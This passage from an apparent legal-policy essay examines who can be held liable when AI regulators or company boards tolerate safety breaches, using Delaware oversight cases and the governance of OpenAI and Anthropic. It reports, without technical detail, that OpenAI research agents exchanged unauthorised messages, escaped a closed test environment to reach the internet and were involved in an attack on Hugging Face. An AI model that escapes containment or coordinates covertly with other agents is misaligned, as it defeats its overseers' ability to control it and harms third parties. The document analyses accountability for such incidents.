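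Revocation is also such a severe penalty that a commission may hesitate to use it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies and soon collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 over destroyed Enron documents, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs, and large companies had one fewer auditor to choose from. If only two or three organisations can audit a frontier model, closing one may leave its clients with nobody to check them. A commission would need smaller penalties too, such as fines, a ban on new clients or a second auditor paid for by the first.

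Ball's proposal could leave victims without compensation. Suppose a private regulator ignores a developer's missing safeguards, and a criminal uses the model to empty someone's bank account. The developer's legal protection may prevent the victim from suing it, and the criminal may be impossible to find. Revoking the private regulator's licence would punish it but wouldn't return the money. Ball's outline doesn't give the victim a claim against the private regulator to replace the lost claim against the developer. Adding one, with compulsory insurance like that of the EU's notified bodies, would give the private regulator a financial reason to act on a breach before it caused harm.

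## Liability of company boards and safety committees

An AI developer's directors can question managers, read internal reports and delay a release without a court order. If they knowingly tolerate a safety breach, any claim against them arises mostly under company law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is Delaware law because both are incorporated there.

Directors of Delaware companies have an oversight duty to set up reporting on their company's central risks and respond to warning signs. They owe this duty to the company, so the usual claimant is a shareholder suing on the company's behalf, and any compensation goes to the company.

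### Whether the board tried to find out

The duty comes from a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The company paid about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for not preventing the payments to doctors. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that required new compliance procedures but paid the shareholders nothing, because he thought their claim was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them, and that a sustained or systematic failure to do so could make them liable.

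The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. AmSouth had compliance staff who reported to the board, so its directors won even though the system had failed.

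Both routes to liability require bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. According to the law firm Goodwin (2019), shareholders must show that directors were "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignored red flags.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board that didn't try to monitor food safety. Three people died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries that contained listeria. Managers had received 10 reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the reports don't appear in the minutes of that year's board meetings, according to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had complied with food regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this didn't show that the board itself was monitoring food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations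 on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on general operations, but they decided whether to include food safety. According to JD Supra, the court thought the duty would be "a chimera" if such reports were enough to meet it for a risk so central to the business. An AI developer's board could fail in the same way if managers brief it on research progress but decide whether to mention that a model escaped from a test. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes that Blue Bell was privately held. A developer's directors can therefore owe this duty even if the company isn't listed on a stock market.

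### Ignoring warnings and breaking the law for profit

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let shareholders sue the directors both for having no reporting system and for ignoring warning signs. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that employees had no way to bring safety concerns to the board, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. At that stage of the case, Zurn had to assume these allegations were true.

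The case settled two months later for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. None of it compensated the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and to provide an ombudsman for employees. These reforms may have helped future passengers more than the money did. Because the case settled, no court made a final ruling on whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

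Massey Energy's shareholders made a more serious accusation, that the company's directors had let managers break mine safety law whenever that was profitable. An explosion at one of its West Virginia coal mines had killed 29 miners in 2010, after years of safety violations. In 2011 the judge, Leo Strine, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors are disloyal if they knowingly let the company seek profit by breaking the law, even if they honestly think shareholders will benefit.

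Strine nevertheless refused to stop another company from buying Massey. The sale ended the shareholders' right to sue on Massey's behalf, and a court dismissed their claims in 2017. An AI developer's directors could escape a claim in the same way if a larger company bought the developer.

The Massey principle could still be very useful for AI, because a large developer can easily afford SB 53's capped penalty. A board that knowingly chose to skip a required test and pay the fine would be disloyal to the company, however profitable the release was.

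Each failure requires different evidence. A shareholder who claims that the board had no reporting system can rely on what the minutes leave out. A shareholder who claims that directors ignored warnings must prove that the warnings reached them. Knowing law-breaking is the hardest to prove, because the shareholder must show that the directors knew the conduct was illegal, and boards rarely record a decision to break the law.

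### Why most claims fail

The bad faith standard defeats many claims because most boards have some kind of reporting system and respond to bad news in some way, and even a weak response usually protects them. Delaware companies can also adopt a clause that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness, but the clause can't cover disloyalty, which includes failing in the duty of oversight.

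A claim belongs to the company, so before suing, shareholders must also ask the directors to bring it or show that asking would be futile because at least half of the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* calls the bar for these claims high but not insurmountable.

A third obstacle is that the duty mainly concerns lawbreaking rather than bad business risks. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because misjudging a market isn't a failure of oversight. Before SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, an AI company's board could have described a dangerous model as a business risk. It can't easily say that now about skipping a test that one of these laws requires, but it still can about a danger that no law covers.

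### OpenAI's committee and the agreement with California

OpenAI has two boards. One governs the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the other governs OpenAI Group, which the foundation controls. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board.

The committee took its current form in 2024 with four members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later worked for the US government's AI testing centre, joined in September 2026. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

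The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the foundation because it is a charity. In September 2025 they warned OpenAI that its charitable mission required safe deployment, and that they would enforce this (MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025)). The next month they let OpenAI restructure in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

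- The company's charter tells its board to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not investors' interests, on safety and security issues.
- The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and gets whatever safety information that board gets, but can't be one of its directors.
- Senior managers will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
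- A San Francisco court will decide disputes about the agreement.

Delaware secured similar terms in a Statement of No Objection (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

This is much more than most companies promise, but the agreement has three weaknesses. The chair's right to information depends on what the company's board receives, so if managers tell neither body about an escaped agent, OpenAI hasn't broken that term. Blue Bell's board had much the same problem.

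The committee's clearest power is also over releases, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The agreement promises the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters in model development, which might cover internal testing. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't published the contract that is supposed to create this right.

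OpenAI's agreement with California lets the company's safety committee halt a release but does not require it to. California could sue if OpenAI took that power away. If the committee instead ignored a dangerous model, the state would probably have to argue that the committee's members had broken their general duties as directors of a charity.

### Anthropic's trust and the White House accord

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds special shares that let it elect some of the directors. In 2023, Anthropic published a plan for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust gets notice of certain major corporate changes, but it can't order the company to halt a release. To stop one, it would have to persuade or replace directors.

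Anthropic's trust doesn't give the public a way to sue. As the company described the arrangement, it can enforce the trust itself, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A trustee who thinks Anthropic should pause therefore has a weaker promise to cite.

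In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to have board committees oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, so neither the government nor the public can sue a company just for breaking it. It could still help a shareholder's claim, because a committee that receives regular reports would find it hard to deny knowing about a danger.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says it is carrying out its accord commitments by giving four outside assessors access to its research. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and will publish two reports. A serious problem in either report would give the directors a clear warning.

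| Body | Who appoints it | What information it gets | Can it stop work? | Who can sue if it doesn't? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Managers' briefings on major releases; the chair also gets the safety information that the company's board gets | It can halt releases; its power over internal testing is unclear | The two attorneys general, mainly under charity law |
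| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees choose new ones, after consulting Anthropic | Notice of certain major corporate changes | Not directly, but it elects directors who can | The company and some large stockholders |
| Board committees under the White House accord | Presumably each company's board | Whatever the company decides to provide | Only if the company's board allows it | Nobody under the accord itself |

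### What OpenAI's committee knew in 2026

The committee has used its powers. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that it had twice formally asked to delay a model and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. But he testified before the Hugging Face attack, so his testimony doesn't show how the committee handled later warning signs.

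OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to the day Kolter testified. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from a supposedly closed test environment, and an internal team noticed such activity later that month. By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked out an internal server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the server and resumed the tests. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

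If those leaders hadn't heard the news, a committee of part-time directors probably hadn't either. This is only an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published what the committee learned before the attack.

The record is clearer after the attack. On 21 July, 56 days after the agent first reached the internet, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls and that the committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI's long post of 26 August doesn't mention the committee, even in its new rules on who can stop a test or approve restarting one.

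OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company's safety determinations "may be" overseen by the committee. That wording doesn't specify who decides which ones the committee sees. OpenAI also reports holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, but doesn't say whether the committee asked it to.

### Would a claim against the directors succeed?

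A claim that OpenAI's board had no reporting system for safety would probably fail. The board has a safety committee that managers brief and that has delayed models, which is far more than Blue Bell's board did about listeria. A shareholder could argue more narrowly that nobody had to tell the directors when agents escaped during internal tests. This argument is stronger because OpenAI has described monitoring its internal models as important for safety, but its monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the attack. However, a gap in a serious system isn't normally bad faith, and OpenAI would answer that it had invested heavily in monitoring and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in an environment it had tested.

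California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has written that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. OpenAI partly concedes this in its August post, which accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though the technical report it published the same day used the milder "could have", as quoted by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. But a shareholder suing the directors would have to show that the directors themselves saw the signals or deliberately avoided seeing them.

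The directors certainly knew about the danger after July. When Christiano joined the board, he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). If OpenAI has another serious escape, its directors won't be able to say they hadn't considered the possibility, but they can point to the steps the company took. OpenAI tightened its test environments, extended its monitoring, and in September paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Even if these steps prove inadequate, they are good evidence against bad faith.

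A Massey claim would need proof that the company broke a law and that the directors knew. Breaking a company policy isn't automatically breaking the law. For example, OpenAI promised that its Preparedness Framework would include specific safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI gave Astra that classification for cybersecurity without first updating the framework. But in May 2026 OpenAI had published a separate, narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. If the promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, breaking it may not violate SB 53, though it could still support a claim that OpenAI misled the public.

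Some critics think talk of "rogue" agents makes it too easy to excuse the people in charge. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators should focus on management's decisions and the design of the test environment. This is right for a claim against directors, because an agent's actions cannot show that a director acted in bad faith. The decision to resume testing in July is more relevant, and it would help to know who made it and whether any director heard about it.

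### The records a shareholder would need

Marchand could sue because he first obtained Blue Bell's records. Delaware lets shareholders demand company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. In 2025 the state narrowed this right mostly to formal documents, such as board minutes and materials given to directors. Shareholders usually can't get emails or technical logs.

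An OpenAI shareholder would most want to see:

- minutes and briefing papers from May to July 2026
- any rule on which incidents managers must report to directors
- the contract that gives the committee its approval right
- records showing whether directors knew that testing had resumed in July

Shareholders of OpenAI Group might not be able to get the safety committee's minutes, because they can demand the records of the company and sometimes its subsidiaries, but the committee belongs to the company's parent, the foundation. However, three of the committee's original four members also sat on the company's board, and as directors they can't claim ignorance of a danger they heard about on the committee. Any papers that the company's board received about the incident would therefore be a good starting point.

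Others have also struggled to get details from OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had redacted many important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Rep. Casar's office told OpenAI that it had failed to release the logs he requested. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI says it has been transparent.

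A shareholder would also want to know what the directors heard about the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the attack. The dismissed employees say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If so, the board may stop hearing about problems even if the dismissals were justified, and directors who know this have a reason to give staff another way to reach them.

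### People harmed by a breach

Hugging Face can't sue OpenAI's directors for failing in their oversight duty, because they owe that duty to OpenAI. It could sue OpenAI itself under ordinary law, or a director who personally took part in a wrong against it. If OpenAI became insolvent, creditors could bring the company's claims against its directors, but any money recovered would go to the company first.

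Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, this does not give them a duty to members of the public. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, shareholders who together own $2 million of stock could sue, so many more people could bring a claim.

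The special rule in OpenAI's charter is stricter than ordinary balancing because directors can't defend a safety decision by saying that a delay would have cost investors money. But it doesn't let outsiders sue either.

Attorneys general can act for the public by asking a court to enforce a charity's purpose, recover misused assets or remove directors. They don't need to own shares or get the board's permission to sue, and the limits on shareholders' records demands don't apply to them. Before OpenAI's restructuring, a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked California's attorney general to investigate the company and take it to court over its charitable assets, but he negotiated the 2025 agreement instead.

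That agreement required the foundation to have a second director who wasn't also on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the restructuring, objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. This is a fair reason to question their independence, but the overlap alone doesn't prove that they neglected safety.

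The main court cases so far don't test the oversight duty. Elon Musk sued over OpenAI's conversion to a business, claiming breach of charitable trust and asking the court to remove chief executive Sam Altman from the board (Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally, along with the foundation and several OpenAI companies, but over alleged deceptive practices and harm to users. California's November suit makes no claim for breach of the 2025 agreement.

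No court seems to have ruled on whether an AI developer's directors failed to oversee safety. The attorneys general are the most likely to seek such a ruling on the foundation's committee. If they decide not to, a person harmed by an AI safety breach will find it almost impossible to force them to.

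## Whether tolerating a breach should be actionable

Currently, a regulator can usually ignore an AI developer's breach without owing anyone compensation, and often without having to explain itself. A legislature could change this by making tolerance of a breach actionable, so that someone could sue for a court order, damages or a penalty.

Lawyers have long argued over the same question about banking supervisors. Giesen's *Regulating regulators through liability* (2006) argues that supervisors should be liable like anyone else, because ordinary duty-of-care rules can already prevent unreasonable results. Legislatures have tended to disagree. *Liability of Financial Supervisors and Resolution Authorities*, which compares EU countries and major jurisdictions elsewhere, describes a growing tendency to limit supervisors' liability. In 2012, for example, the Netherlands restricted it to gross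 negligence and bad faith.

### What a regulator loses by doing nothing

A regulator that enforces a rule pays for investigators and lawyers and risks an embarrassing defeat. If it does nothing, other people bear the harm. Its staff may care a great deal about safety, but its budget gives it a reason to avoid difficult cases. Making the regulator pay for some of the harm would weaken that reason.

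A regulator's reluctance also affects companies it never investigates. Szilagyi, in *Regulatory dilution and financial misconduct*, writes that banks considering a doubtful strategy weigh its profits against the chance of detection, the likely penalty and who would bear that penalty. An AI developer thinking of skipping a test can make the same calculation. In Repullo's mathematical model in *Regulation, Supervision, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2025), a tougher supervisor leads a bank to take less risk.

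The best-known evidence that enforcement matters comes from laws against insider trading, meaning trading shares on confidential information. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, studied all 103 countries with stock markets. Of these, 87 had such a law, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. After controlling for other influences, they found that passing a law made no difference to a country's cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding its companies' shares, but that this cost fell significantly after the first prosecution.

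Bhattacharya and Daouk's later work suggests that an unenforced law can even do harm. *When No Law is Better than a Good Law* (2009) found that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed an insider trading law and didn't enforce it. This may be because honest traders obeyed the law and left the profits to those who didn't. Unenforced AI rules could have a similar effect if careful developers spend months on required tests while a careless competitor skips them and releases its model first.

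These findings have limits, partly because countries that start prosecuting insider traders may be improving their courts at the same time. *Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness*, which covers 48 countries from 1980 to 2003, found that first enforcement made share prices more informative mainly in developed markets and did little where legal institutions were poor. AI safety also has no market price that would show whether a first penalty had worked. Above all, the research shows that enforcement matters, but not that letting people sue regulators leads to more of it.

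Data protection gives some reason to doubt that a right to sue would strengthen enforcement. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, people in the EU can already go to court if an authority doesn't deal with their complaint. Yet the campaign group noyb calculated in *Data Protection Day* that only 1.3% of cases before EU authorities end in a fine. One of the more active authorities reached 6.84%. The figures cover 2018 to 2023, according to Decision Marketing's *Revealed*.

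A low rate of fines doesn't prove that the authorities tolerated breaches, because some complaints are unfounded and an authority can order a company to change its practices without fining it. The total value of fines can also mislead, by making enforcement look stronger than it is. The law firm CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) counts about €6.11 billion in fines by 2026, but a single €1.2 billion fine against Meta accounts for almost a fifth of that. An AI regulator should publish the number of breaches it confirmed and then left without any response, which would be more useful than either figure.

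### Victims and industry pressure

Holding a regulator liable could also help victims when the developer has gone bankrupt or can't be found. The usual objection is that taxpayers would be paying for a company's wrong, so victims should have to claim against the company first. If the company can't pay, it isn't obvious that an injured patient should bear the whole loss when the public's own regulator neglected to enforce the rules.

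A legislature could charge developers a levy instead of using taxes, and Illinois already charges them for part of the cost of running its AI law. But no agency or levy could cover the losses from a catastrophe with thousands of victims. If the main purpose is to compensate people, a fund can do it more cheaply than lawsuits that depend on what an official was thinking.

The argument from industry pressure seems stronger. A developer can appeal against a fine, lobby ministers and offer officials better-paid jobs, while the people at risk usually have no way to challenge a regulator's failure to impose a fine. Stanley and Wdowin (2018), in *Getting Regulation Right*, list signs that a regulator has become too close to its industry, including advance notice of inspections and frequent movement of staff between the two. They give the example of Hector Sants, who ran Britain's financial regulator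 from 2007 to 2012 and joined Barclays six months after leaving.

AI regulators are especially vulnerable to capture because developers employ many of the few people who understand the most advanced models. Restricting officials' next jobs would address the problem more directly than liability would. But a claimant suing over a tolerated breach would not have to prove that the regulator was captured, only that it had no good reason for doing nothing.

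### What road repairs show about over-cautious officials

Opponents worry that damages claims would make agencies as defensive as prosecutions might make individual officials. Stanley and Wdowin write that many regulators already avoid decisive action because they fear being blamed if something goes wrong.

Halliday, Ilan and Scott, in *The Public Management of Liability Risks*, tested this worry on councils that maintain roads. They surveyed every council in Scotland and Ireland, then studied three Scottish and four Irish ones in depth in 2008 and 2009. The comparison was useful because people could sue a Scottish council for failing to repair a road, whereas an Irish council was liable only if it repaired one badly.

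The researchers found only limited evidence of excessive caution. A minority of Irish councils had stopped maintaining some roads for fear of claims. That was rational, because under the Irish rule a council could be liable for filling a pothole carelessly but not for leaving it alone. Regulators in England are in a similar position, since they can be liable for harm they cause but seldom for harm they fail to prevent. The Irish experience suggests that liability for actions alone can encourage inaction, which favours making some omissions actionable.

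Claims did not overwhelm the councils either. Scottish councils received an average of 202 road claims each in 2006, compared with 225 to 267 a year in the early 1990s. Public liability cover made up about 20% of one council's insurance premium and 8% of another's.

However, Scottish councils had learned to satisfy the law without making people much safer. At one council, workers patched a pavement that buses kept breaking, and joked that the patch would fail by the afternoon. The repair protected the council from claims until the next inspection, which could be months away, even though pedestrians could still fall there. An AI regulator could protect itself in a similar way by answering every report with the same letter.

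Money also influenced the councils less than economists might expect. The Scottish roads departments didn't pay directly for the claims against them, but followed their profession's code of practice anyway. The most active Irish council had an insurer that paid every claim in full, and one keen official was largely responsible for the council's efforts.

Some of this carries over to AI. The form of liability will probably affect how a regulator behaves, and a respected professional code could do more than the threat of damages. The number of claims is a much weaker guide, because potholes are common and inspectors can measure them in millimetres, while AI breaches are rarer and harder to assess, and some could do far more damage.

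### What financial supervisors think of liability

Financial supervisors are a closer comparison, since they oversee complex private companies and depend on them for information. *Liability of financial regulators* (Dijkstra, 2009) analysed the incentives of Dutch supervisors and concluded that liability was more likely to deter them too little than to make them defensive, partly because deposit guarantees and insurance reduce the effect of claims.

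In mid-2013, 105 senior staff at 43 financial supervisors in 27 EU countries answered a survey about liability. Most considered the effect of liability neutral or positive. Those who thought the law limited their organisation's liability gave much the same answers as those who didn't.

The respondents were giving opinions about their own work, and few came from any one authority, so the survey can't show how they would behave in a real case. It still weakens the claim that supervisors need immunity to do their jobs, but it also weakens the case for liability, because if limiting liability makes no difference to supervisors, extending it might not either.

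### Litigation, priorities and unopened reports

Even a claim that fails can be expensive, as the BCCI case against the Bank of England showed. A small AI regulator's best engineers could spend months preparing evidence, which would leave less time for dangerous models. A duty to give reasons would take much less work, since the regulator would mostly be producing records it should already have. Damages claims would need an early stage at which a judge could dismiss weak ones.

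Lord Hoffmann, a former senior British judge, objected to holding public bodies liable because judges shouldn't decide how those bodies spend their money. In a 2009 speech he called a proposal to extend their liability "an absolutely terrible idea", according to Counsel's *Hoffmann wants public body proposal dropped* (2009). His objection works against damages for mere carelessness, because a court would have to decide whether the regulator should have investigated one model rather than another. It has little force against a duty to make a decision, because a judge can enforce that duty without ranking the regulator's priorities.

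The most awkward objection for AI is that an agency liable only for breaches it knows about has a reason not to find out about them, as does an official who fears prosecution. The agency might ask for briefings by phone so that no record exists. This could seriously damage oversight, because much of what regulators know about frontier models comes from developers' incident reports. The answer is to treat a regulator as knowing whatever information it has received.

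### Why England dropped a similar reform

In July 2008 the Law Commission made the proposal that annoyed Lord Hoffmann. It suggested that people should be able to claim damages from public bodies for "serious fault", provided the relevant law was meant to benefit people like the claimant. In return, public bodies would no longer be liable for ordinary carelessness in "truly public" work.

To show that the change would be moderate, the Commission examined the 121 successful judicial reviews heard in 2007. It thought 18 of them, or about 15%, would have met the new test. It also commissioned a review of research on whether liability makes public bodies defensive or improves their work, which concluded that there was no general answer. Percival (2019), who managed the Commission's public law team at the time, gives these details in *The challenge of public law law reform*.

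The plan for judicial review got a mixed response. Almost all responses to the plan for negligence were hostile, including those from leading academics. The government rejected both plans outright about six months after the consultation closed. The Commission couldn't reassure ministers about the cost because nobody had reliable figures on how much compensation public bodies already paid. It dropped the plans in May 2010, although it still thought there were good arguments for reform, according to WiredGov's *Administrative Redress*.

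The missing figures never appeared. Two government departments later tried publishing their compensation payments, but the government decided not to make publication compulsory, as the Law Commission's *Administrative Redress* page records.

The idea failed because the government, which would have been the main defendant, opposed it. That is weak evidence that the idea was unsound. The cost of a rule for one new AI regulator would be easier to estimate than the cost of a rule for every public body in the country, especially if the regulator had to publish its complaints, decisions and compensation payments from its first day.

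### Learning from mistakes instead of punishing them

Some critics think the whole approach is wrong. Hodges (2020), in *Science-Based Regulation in Financial Services*, argues that people improve safety when they can admit mistakes without fear. His model is civil aviation, where an open culture lets people report errors so that others can learn. He contrasts this with the Australian inquiry into banking misconduct, which called for public denunciation and punishment without citing evidence that either would deter anyone.

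Hodges considers the evidence for deterrence unimpressive and adds that senior managers may be unable to control thousands of staff. His view is hard to reconcile with the insider trading research, but the two partly concern different behaviour. Insider traders usually know they are breaking the law and hope to get away with it, unlike a pilot who misreads an instrument.

An oversight body can tolerate a breach by mistake or by choice. If an analyst fails to see why a missing test matters, punishing her would teach her colleagues to keep quiet. But when a director shelves a case to please a minister, it's hard to see what a blame-free discussion would add. Hodges's approach allows for this distinction, since he describes aviation's culture as "just" as well as open, with consequences where necessary.

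His argument is therefore a good reason to aim claims at the agency rather than individual staff, and to reserve damages for the agency's worst failures. (The new UK offence would punish the official personally, but only for very serious misconduct.) The argument does little to justify letting a regulator withhold its mistakes, because nobody else can learn from a decision it never explains.

### A worked example with invented numbers

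A simple model shows why both too little liability and too much can go wrong. Suppose a regulator hears that a developer has skipped a required test. If nobody acts, the AI system might cause £100 million of harm. Suspending it would prevent the harm but cost the regulator £1 million and the system's users £4 million. The figures are illustrative.

The public is better off with a suspension if the expected harm is more than £5 million, which means that the chance of harm is above 5%. The regulator sees different numbers. It has to spend £1 million to act, and if it does nothing and disaster follows, suppose the criticism is as bad for it as losing £5 million. If it also has to pay damages of D million pounds for harm it failed to prevent, it will act when:

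chance of harm × (D + 5) > 1

With no liability, the regulator acts only if the chance of harm is above 20%. If it has to pay for the whole £100 million, it acts whenever the chance is above about 1%, because it pays for harm it fails to prevent but not for the £4 million that a needless suspension costs users. Capping its liability at £15 million gives exactly the right threshold of 5%.

| Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of suspension | Best for the public | No liability | Full liability for inaction | Damages capped at £15 million |
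| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | £0.5 million | £5 million | Don't suspend | Doesn't suspend | Doesn't suspend | Doesn't suspend |
| 3% | £3 million | £5 million | Don't suspend | Doesn't suspend | Suspends | Doesn't suspend |
| 10% | £10 million | £5 million | Suspend | Doesn't suspend | Suspends | Suspends |
| 30% | £30 million | £5 million | Suspend | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends |

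Without liability, the regulator ignores the report where the chance of harm is 10%, and the public loses £5 million on average. With full liability, it suspends the system where the chance of harm is 3%, and the public loses £2 million. With different numbers, over-enforcement could easily be the more expensive mistake.

A rule based on fault could also work. If courts awarded full damages only where the chance of harm had been above 5%, the regulator would have a reason to act only on reports of risks above that threshold. But nobody can measure the chance that precisely, and a judge looking back after a disaster may overestimate it. A regulator that expected this would start suspending harmless systems.

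The model also assumes that paying damages hurts the regulator. If the treasury pays instead, the regulator behaves almost as if it had no liability, unless the publicity bothers it.

### Designing a rule

The rule should apply only to breaches that could cause death, serious injury or major damage if they continue, such as running agents without the monitoring the law requires. Filing a form a week late shouldn't count. The regulator must also have had the power to act.

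The duty to respond should start with the breach, before anyone gets hurt, because a missing safeguard may be the only warning a regulator gets. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervising after the fact becomes ineffective with autonomous AI, because an agent chooses its own way to reach a goal and may do something nobody foresaw. Microsoft helped to fund the research.

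The regulator should count as knowing about a breach once it has received a written report that identifies the developer, the rule and the evidence. It should have to log every report within a few days, and if it doesn't, a court should treat it as having read the report. Reports will often be incomplete because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a developer knows its model's weaknesses, while the business using the model knows what could go wrong in practice. The regulator should therefore have to ask for obvious missing facts before it rejects a report.

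How much fault a claimant has to prove should depend on the remedy. A claimant who only wants the agency to make a decision shouldn't have to prove any, because a missed deadline is enough evidence. For damages, requiring only carelessness would lead judges to reconsider too many difficult choices, while requiring bad faith would defeat nearly every claim, as it did the BCCI depositors'. Recklessness, meaning that the agency unreasonably ignored a serious danger it knew about, is a sensible middle position. A court should consider what the agency's staff knew collectively, so that the agency can't escape liability because no single team had all the facts.

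The right to a decision needs limits. According to MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints*, European data protection authorities reported record numbers of complaints in 2025, which may be partly due to AI. An AI regulator should be able to answer identical complaints with one published decision and quickly dismiss complaints that lack evidence.

The right to bring a case could sensibly go to people at particular risk, whistleblowers, companies that build on the model and recognised campaign groups. Campaign groups can afford cases that individuals can't. noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), for example, says the group will challenge inactive data protection authorities. Only people who have suffered harm should be able to claim damages. In the United States, a federal law would also have to satisfy constitutional rules on standing, so a company that depends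 on the model would be a safer claimant than a worried member of the public.

Remedies should become stricter if the regulator keeps failing:

- It has to give written reasons by a deadline.
- If it misses the deadline, a court orders it to decide by a new date.
- If its reasons are unlawful or have nothing to do with the breach, the court orders it to decide again.
- If it was reckless and someone suffered harm, it pays damages up to a cap.

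Private overseers should also risk losing their licences, but a new claim for damages against them is less urgent because ordinary negligence law often covers them.

The cap on damages is hard to set because damages must affect the agency to change its behaviour, but taking them from its budget leaves it with fewer inspectors. A legislature could have the treasury pay most of the award and require the head of the agency to explain the failure in public.

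Finally, a regulator that set its priorities honestly needs a defence. It should win if records from the time show that it weighed the breach against its other work, had a sensible reason for waiting and took any easy steps in the meantime, such as telling the developer to stop. It should also have set a date to review the breach. This defence shouldn't cover a policy of never enforcing a particular rule. If the legislature hasn't provided enough money to enforce it, the regulator should say so openly.

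### Three packages and two cases

A legislature could combine these choices in several ways. The packages below differ mainly in what they try to achieve:

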